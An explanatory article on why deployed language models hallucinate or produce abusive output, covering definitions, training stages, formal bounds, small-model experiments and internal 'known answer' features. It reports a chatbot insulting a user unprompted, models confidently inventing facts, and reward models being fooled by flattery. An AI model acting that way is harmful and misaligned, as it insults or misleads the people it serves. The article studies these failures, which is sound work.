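# Hallucination and Abusive Output in Deployed Language Models

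## What are hallucination and abusive output, and how is a chatbot made?

A chatbot is a program that replies to people in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The companies that run chatbots train these models further to be accurate and polite. This mostly works, but two kinds of failure remain. One is hallucination, in which the model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. The other is abusive output, which is much rarer and occurs when the model insults, demeans or threatens a person who did not ask for it.

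Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the initials, and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied "I don't know". One organization that uses these initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

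In one case of abusive output, Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, told a user who wanted help with website code to "get lost". Tencent confirmed from its logs that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply (EyeShenzhen, 2026).

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Plausibility matters because gibberish doesn't mislead people. Presentation also matters, because a guess labeled as a guess is not passed off as fact. Fabrication is a narrower class of hallucination in which the model invents a specific detail, such as a date, a quotation or a court case, as in the PGGB answers. A summary that describes a company's bad quarter as a good one is also a hallucination, though it may contain no invented detail.

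Researchers disagree about which standard to use when judging whether an output is false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then extended it to any passage that the source document doesn't support, even if the passage is true. It came to mean factual error in general only later, as people began asking models questions without supplying a document.

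Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on whether we use the older or newer sense. Suppose a user gives a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general questions might call it correct.

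Hallucinations are usually classed as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text that the user supplied. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. The definition of extrinsic hallucination is less settled. In older usage, it covered any statement that the supplied text could not verify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines it as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Its example is a request to describe a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. No such shop exists, so nothing in the training data can support the description the model gives.

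Bang and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from a lack of what they call factuality. Asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 might answer Tokyo. That is wrong, because the Paris games have since taken place, but it is consistent with the training data, so by their definition it is not a hallucination. They insist on the distinction because the two problems have different remedies. Declining to answer prevents a model from inventing facts but adds no knowledge, whereas providing new documents can correct outdated knowledge.

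The distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to commercial chatbots because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. The person who asked about the Olympics is also misinformed either way. The broader sense is therefore more useful for deployed systems. In that sense, a statement is false if it misdescribes the world, or if it misdescribes a supplied text that the chatbot was asked to report.

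Liu and colleagues try to fit all of these senses into one definition. Whoever runs a test must first fix a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), specify which part of it the model can see, and choose a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. The tester then breaks the output $y$ into a set of separate claims, $C(y)$, and a function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ marks each claim $c$, given the input $x$, as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

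$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{such that}\ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

The choice of $P$ then settles the Holmes dispute. The reply is a hallucination if the passage outranks the world, but not if the world outranks the passage. A claim that nobody can check is labeled unknown and does not count as a hallucination. A single false claim among fifty makes the whole reply a hallucination, so the same model will look much worse on a test that counts replies than on one that counts claims.

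### The case for other words

Some researchers think "hallucination" is the wrong word. In psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and a text model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false details that a patient supplies without recognising them as false or meaning to deceive. They concede that fewer people know the word. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, make the same case but add that speech-recognition programs that transcribe words nobody spoke come closer to hallucinating, because they start from a sound signal. They class a model that repeats an error from its training data as misinformed rather than confabulating.

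*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next, under identical instructions. This category is useful but leaves out misconceptions that the model repeats every time. Because "confabulation" has both a broader and a narrower sense, it is no more precise than "hallucination" unless the writer says which sense is meant.

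The other candidate term is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to truth. Researchers at the University of Glasgow applied it to ChatGPT in 2024, arguing that a program that merely predicts the next word is indifferent to whether the sentence is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index to measure that indifference, and covers flattery and misleading half-truths as well as fabrication. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a reply in Times Higher Education, argues that the Glasgow researchers misunderstood both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral.

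Whoever is right about Frankfurt, "bullshit" is a poor term for counting errors. If indifference to truth makes a statement bullshit, then a correct answer from the same program also qualifies. Researchers can partly test whether models are indifferent by checking whether a model's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy. People still use "hallucination" mostly because it is already the common term, and it is harmless enough as long as nobody takes the metaphor literally.

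### What counts as abusive output

Whether language is abusive depends on whether the person wanted it, not on whether it is true. Swearing is not abuse when the user swears cheerfully and enjoys the chatbot swearing back, and insults are not abuse when the user asked for a comic "roast". But a reply can demean someone without using any rude words, for instance by telling a struggling student that they are not worth anyone's time. A filter that looks for swear words will therefore flag some harmless replies and miss some abusive ones.

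Abuse also differs from harmful content that a user requests. If someone asks for a threatening letter to send to a neighbour and the model writes it, the fault lies in compliance: the model should have refused. With abusive output the model departs from the request, and the person on the receiving end is typically the one who asked for help. (Insults that people extract by deliberately defeating a model's safeguards are a matter for security research.)

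A chatbot's insult is harder to classify when the user was rude first. It still fits the definition, because rudeness is not a request for insults. But it differs from an insult that follows a polite question about code, and a careful researcher would count the two separately.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

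$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}).$$

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text, and the model predicts each next token. Each prediction receives a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 90% gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to reduce the penalty. True or courteous predictions lower the penalty only to the extent that the text itself is true or courteous.

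The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but is hard to talk to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a strong base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governorship of Florida, a deadline on internet gambling, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. A base model treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

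Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests paired with good replies and trains the model to reproduce the replies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) credits this step with producing a model that answers a request instead of continuing the text. According to Lambert, this is largely where the model learns the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions.

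Next comes preference training, which makes replies that people or graders prefer more likely and other replies less likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several replies to the same request. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score $r$. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices: the probability that people prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$ is

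$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%. The chatbot model then generates fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable, while a constraint keeps the model from drifting too far. The reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and *What Broke & Why* warns that flattery and padding can fool it.

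Direct preference optimization takes less compute and does not use a reward model. It uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to favour the preferred reply, again limiting how far the model may move from a fixed reference copy.

OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of 2022, which Türkoğlu summarizes, tested this kind of training with feedback from about 40 people, mostly English speakers. On summaries and question-answering tasks, InstructGPT added information absent from the supplied text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, which did not have this training. On a test of toxic language, it produced fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but without that request the advantage disappeared. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current ones behave.

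The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a program decides the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The method needs tasks with a reliable check, which many requests to chatbots don't have.

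After training, the company running the chatbot adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's messages. These might set a tone, name forbidden topics or tell the model to admit uncertainty. The company can rewrite them quickly because they don't change the model's weights. The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one sequence of tokens, and the instructions work only by changing which tokens are likely to come next, so the model is not guaranteed to follow them.

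Finally, the chatbot turns the model's probabilities into words. It usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%. At half the normal temperature, the alternative's probability falls to about 1%, and at double it rises to 25%. Higher temperatures make replies more varied and, as de Boer and colleagues note, increase the risk of error. Lowering the temperature does not fix errors that occur because the model's most probable token is wrong.

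Because of sampling, one question can produce several answers. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. Sampling also sometimes produces unlikely replies. If each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a certain kind of insult, a service that sends ten million replies a day will send about ten such insults daily, on average.

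### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Similarly, if a chatbot gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level if about 70 are right, and overconfident if only 50 are. The confidence may be a figure in the model's output, or one implied by the probabilities it assigns to its own words. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Where it rains on three days in ten, one who predicts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

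Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, answered 22 correctly and got 26 wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1, answered 24 correctly and got 75 wrong. Judged on correct answers alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model was wrong on 26% of all the questions and 54% of those it attempted, and either figure could be reported as its "hallucination rate".

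## Why does learning from text lead a model to invent facts?

Language models invent birthdays, book titles and court cases even though most of what people write about these things is true. Mistakes in the training data explain some cases, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from is true. They presented the argument in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026.

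Any proof that learning from text leads a model to invent facts has to account for models that never err. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only recites its training documents. But pretraining optimizes models to predict text, and both of these predict new text very poorly. The proof therefore links errors to good prediction by showing that models that predict well make them.

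### From sorting statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the easier task of judging whether they are valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. For birthdays, $V$ contains each person's correct date and "I don't know", and $E$ contains every wrong date. In the "Is it valid?" problem, a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) receives one statement at a time and labels it valid or erroneous. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from $E$, with each error equally likely.

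A language model can do this sorting because it assigns a probability $\hat p(x)$ to every statement $x$. The rule is to label $x$ valid if $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and to label it erroneous otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of statements that the model mislabels under this rule, and let $\text{err}$ be the share of errors among the statements it writes. Then

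$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration on the statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the gap between how often the model writes one of these statements and how often one appears in the training text.

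The proof treats errors that the classifier accepts separately from valid statements that it rejects. The classifier accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$. The same error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the sorting test, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test.

The argument needs one more step for rejected valid statements, which are true statements to which the model assigns a low probability, at most $1/|E|$. If they make up 30% of the training text, then low-probability statements must also make up 30% of a calibrated model's output. There are only $|V|$ valid statements, so the low-probability ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, which is a small share, and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

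A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Ignoring "I don't know" as an answer for now, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. No statement lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the true error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

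Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know", although the training text always gives a date. It makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training text, so $\delta$ is 1. The right-hand side of the bound drops below zero, so the bound no longer implies any errors. A model can avoid inventing dates this way, but it will be badly calibrated.

Pretraining, however, pushes $\delta$ toward zero. Suppose 70% of a model's output goes to statements above the threshold, compared with only 60% of the training text, so that $\delta$ is 0.1. Scaling the probabilities of those statements down a little, and the others up to match, would lower the average penalty $-\log p$ that pretraining minimizes. OpenAI's preprint shows that the slope of the penalty under this rescaling has size exactly $\delta$. If the model is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment,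 the slope is zero when training reaches a minimum, and so is $\delta$.

This is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that treats all statements as equally likely satisfies it. Some evidence suggests that real base models satisfy stronger forms. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that choosing among four letters differs from generating statements.

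### Facts with no pattern

With the other two terms small, the error rate depends on how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Country capitals are arbitrary, but they appear so often in the training text that models rarely get them wrong. If the text never mentions a person, a model can't learn that person's birthday from either patterns or repetition.

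Statisticians can estimate how common the facts missing from a body of text are, even though nobody can count them. Alan Turing devised the method and I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a sample of $N$ examples from some source, the share that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. This works because an example removed at random from the sample is like a new draw, and it is absent from the rest only if it appeared once. The estimate is accurate for large samples. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, an estimate from a million examples is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance at least 99% of the time.

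Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate to hallucination. One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that makes up whole sentences like this one will nearly always write false ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, which a reader has to learn from observation, from systematic facts, such as sums, whose truth follows from rules. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and Vempala would expect a calibrated model to invent about half of the lunches it describes.

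Their theorem did not cover questions or abstentions, and the 2025 preprint added both. It calls a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, not counting examples that reply "I don't know". The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the total number of training examples, $N$. The preprint assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model for which

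$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and the 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for random variation in the sample and shrinks as $N$ grows.

The proof relies on the fact that if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, training would have gone the same way whatever the date. We can therefore imagine picking the date after training ends, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss on it. Half of the classifier's decisions about such dates are wrong, and doubling that gives an error rate of nearly 100% whenever the model names a date for such a person.

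This example assumes a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates, and ignores miscalibration. With a million training examples, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.118, so the bound is about 0.08. With a hundred million examples, the third term falls to about 0.015 and the bound rises to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate stays below a ceiling, and the table compares that ceiling with the bound.

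| Training examples | Error rate is at least | The calibrated learner's error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee (the bound is negative) | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |

OpenAI's preprint gives a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. "At least" is slightly too strong. With 364 possible wrong dates for each birthday, the minimum error rate guaranteed by the proof never exceeds 19.5%, and with a million training examples it is less than half of that. The lower figure arises because the proof is imprecise for smaller training sets, and doesn't mean that they cause fewer errors. The rule is a good approximation for very large training sets, and the preprint's upper bound shows that a calibrated model's error rate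 need not be much higher than 20%.

The 20% in this rule is a share of training examples, not of people. If eight of ten birthday examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different obscure person's, the singleton rate is 20%, though two of the three people are singletons. The error rate likewise applies only if users ask about Einstein as often as the training text mentions him.

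The learner in the table gets singletons right because it memorizes every birthday it has seen, even once. It makes errors only about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and singletons matter because they show how many such people there are. The learner says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does and guesses the rest of the time, so adding abstentions to the training text doesn't stop a calibrated model from guessing.

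### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control every fact in the training data. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. By changing how often records repeated, they raised the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

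The direction fits the theory, but the slope is about half of what the rule of thumb suggests. This is still consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of one-off facts. Anyone using the rule to predict a real model's error rate would need to know both quantities.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models worse calibrated. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model from Google, on invented biographies, of which about 28% appeared once. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. On two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The experiments support the claim that worsening a model's calibration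 can reduce hallucination, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and on when the examples were repeated.

### When the facts are available

Missing facts can't explain every error. OpenAI's preprint reports a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some answers were as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, and the question contains everything needed to find it.

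The error arises because the model receives the word as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, and has no direct access to the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two models learned from similar text, as the preprint assumes, the training data did not cause the error.

The validity bound covers this case too, because a classifier can fail for lack of a suitable model as well as for lack of facts. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. The correct ending for "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for the same sentence about a man it is "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each. If the openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least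 half the time, however much text it learns from.

A poor model may also explain invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most book and article titles appear in many places, and few should be singletons. By the singleton argument alone, models should rarely invent titles, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model has limited room to store titles alongside everything else it learns. This is plausible, but neither they nor Kalai and colleagues tested it.

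Errors that a model copies from its training text are easier to explain. If many people repeat a conspiracy theory or misconception, a model that predicts their writing well will repeat it too. Later training removes some of these errors.

Other errors come from questions unlike anything in the training text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true list of names can follow. The model could break off and state that it can't answer, but people rarely start such a sentence only to retract it, so a good predictor of text will give that ending a low probability. Errors also come from questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as the contents of a securely encrypted message.

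A model can also have the relevant fact and still give the wrong answer because a more common association overrides it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking in ordinary text, even though the car has to get to the car wash.

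Hu and colleagues built two sets of questions. In the first, a description fits two similar scientists until a last detail rules one of them out. For example, a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity should lead to Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein, but the phrase "special relativity" is strongly associated with Einstein. Across 2,925 questions, eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates between 2.5% and 37.2% when they had to reply with just a name. Models often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact.

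The second set has 500 questions about everyday choices like the car wash. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Because the researchers designed the questions to mislead, these figures don't measure how often such errors happen in normal use. Many people would call bad advice about a car wash a reasoning error rather than a hallucination. The scientist questions are better examples of hallucination, because the model states the wrong name as fact.

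The evidence that frequency causes these errors is weaker than the evidence that the errors occur. Hu and colleagues prove that a model will favor a common association over the correct one, with odds that depend on how often each appears in the training text. But they assume that the details of the prompt don't change the relative weight of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the result. They acknowledge that a model may avoid the error if it has seen both cues together during training and learned which one matters.

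### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They list every model, at every stage of its training, and every possible question. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n, so each model is wrong about every question from its own number onward.

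The proof is valid, but it defines the truth specifically to contradict the models, whereas real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what a chatbot says. The theorem shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, which is much weaker than showing that every model is wrong about things people ask in this one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the construction and concedes that it needs a truth defined outside the list of models. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. That is a fair reply for some mathematical problems, but not for facts such as people's birthdays.

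Errors on infinitely many questions can also be very rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only nine are below a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts an even stronger form of the theorem, in which every model gets answers wrong under the same ground truth, but still argues that hallucinations can be rare enough not to matter.

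Xu and colleagues also allow exactly one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is a hallucination when the correct output is a date. Kalai and colleagues disagree. Their OpenAI preprint describes a system that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers not to take their own theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that allowing "I don't know" also avoids the conclusion of another impossibility theorem, by Bastounis, about systems that must reason consistently.

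*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that, in formal mathematics, a program that always finishes can avoid false answers only by abstaining on some questions that have a provable answer. The paper considers a program that must say "yes" to every statement that a standard system of axioms can prove and "no" to every statement that the system can refute. For all other statements, it may say anything, including "I don't know". No program that always finishes can do this for any consistent system of axioms rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real chatbots hallucinate.

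Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner that sees only valid sentences of an unknown language, and gets no feedback on its mistakes, can eventually produce new sentences that are all valid (recounted in Das and Srivastava, 2026, *Innovation*). The learner can do this even if it never identifies the language. But for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. OpenAI's preprint cites Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work for this, together with a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas.

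Das and Srivastava asked whether a model could avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. In Kalai and Vempala's setting it can't, as long as it makes statements that are absent from its training text. Very few of the possible unseen statements are true, and the text doesn't indicate which. A model will therefore write mostly false ones if it spreads its probability over many of them, and will almost certainly pick the wrong ones if it concentrates it on a few.

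This result depends on treating all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen. The setting also defines truth by the source, so if a model learns from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as false. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping the model from saying new things.

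Hallucination is therefore inevitable for a calibrated base model on facts with no pattern, and for a system that must answer every question when the questions include some that no program can settle. It is not inevitable for a chatbot that may decline to answer. But the database with a calculator is a poor substitute for a chatbot, and none of these theorems resolves the practical question of how many correct answers a model must give up for each error it avoids.

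### What the theorems leave out

The validity bound holds for any model, but only pretraining gives a reason to expect a small $\delta$. Post-training can make $\delta$ large, and the bound then allows a model that never hallucinates. So the theorem explains why pretraining leads models to invent facts, but not why finished chatbots still do it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to scoring rules that reward guessing.

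The theorems also assume that users' questions resemble the training text. Real questions differ from it, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to increase errors. The theorems also count every error equally, so an invented meaning for an acronym counts as much as an invented weight limit for an elevator, and a biography with one false date counts as much as one with twenty. Some errors depend on context the user never typed. For example, an answer about cellphones may be true and still mislead someone who was asking about landlines.

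Companies rarely release the training data for their commercial models, so outsiders can't count the singletons and can't easily check the predictions. Miao and Kearns, and later Das and Srivastava, therefore used small models they had trained themselves.

Finally, the theorems count errors regardless of the model's confidence. A base model trained on many mentions of Einstein's birthday puts nearly all of its probability on one date. For a person whose birthday wasn't in the training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the whole year. The chatbot then draws one date in each case, and the two answers look equally confident because the user can't see the probabilities behind them.

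## Does a model hold internal signs that it does not know the answer?

Users see only a chatbot's words, but anyone with the model's weights can also record the calculations behind them. A model passes its text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If hidden states differ when the model is making something up, a developer could use them to flag the error or make the chatbot decline to answer.

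A model's hidden states can help detect wrong answers only if they contain a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. For the model to benefit without outside help, its later calculations must use that signal. For one detector to work on everything people ask, the signal must carry over to subjects that the detector's training didn't cover. The evidence is strong that a signal exists, mixed on whether models use it, and weakest on whether it carries over.

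### A default tendency to decline

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it processes familiar and unfamiliar names. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with one recognizable idea, such as a sport or a first name. They estimated how much each feature strengthened or weakened the others.

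When researchers gave a model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses an obscure name, it continued with "pickleball", much as a base model would. When they asked the same question in chat form, it apologized and declined to answer. Features related to sport still favored naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features favored an apology more strongly. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the chatbot anything, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further.

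The researchers then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Jordan's name activated features specific to him, which activated a set of "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model answered basketball instead of apologizing.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features by hand. When they boosted the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes that did work were also large compared with the model's natural activity. The account is probably right, but it leaves out part of the mechanism.

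It also suggests why the model sometimes fabricates an answer when its default is to decline. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous image recognition paper by other people. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and the model apparently could not recall a paper he wrote. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. Whether the model declines therefore seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether it has the particular fact.

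In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into features, to find features active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

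Boosting the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues partly explained the mechanism by showing that the "unknown" feature reduces how much later parts of the model draw on the name, so the model retrieves less about it.

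Recognition features found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have connected a recognition signal already learned in pretraining to refusal.

### Reading the signal with a probe

Tracing features takes a lot of work for each question. A probe is simpler. The researcher asks the model many questions with known answers, marks each reply right or wrong, and records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe then estimates the probability that a reply is wrong as

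$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model alone. The researcher then tests the probe on replies it hasn't seen. The usual score is the AUC, which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

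How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely, then tried probes at different points in the text. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", the part that makes the answer right or wrong. Earlier researchers had mostly used the last token of the reply or of the question. The table gives AUCs for trivia questions, and its first row shows a method that needs no probe.

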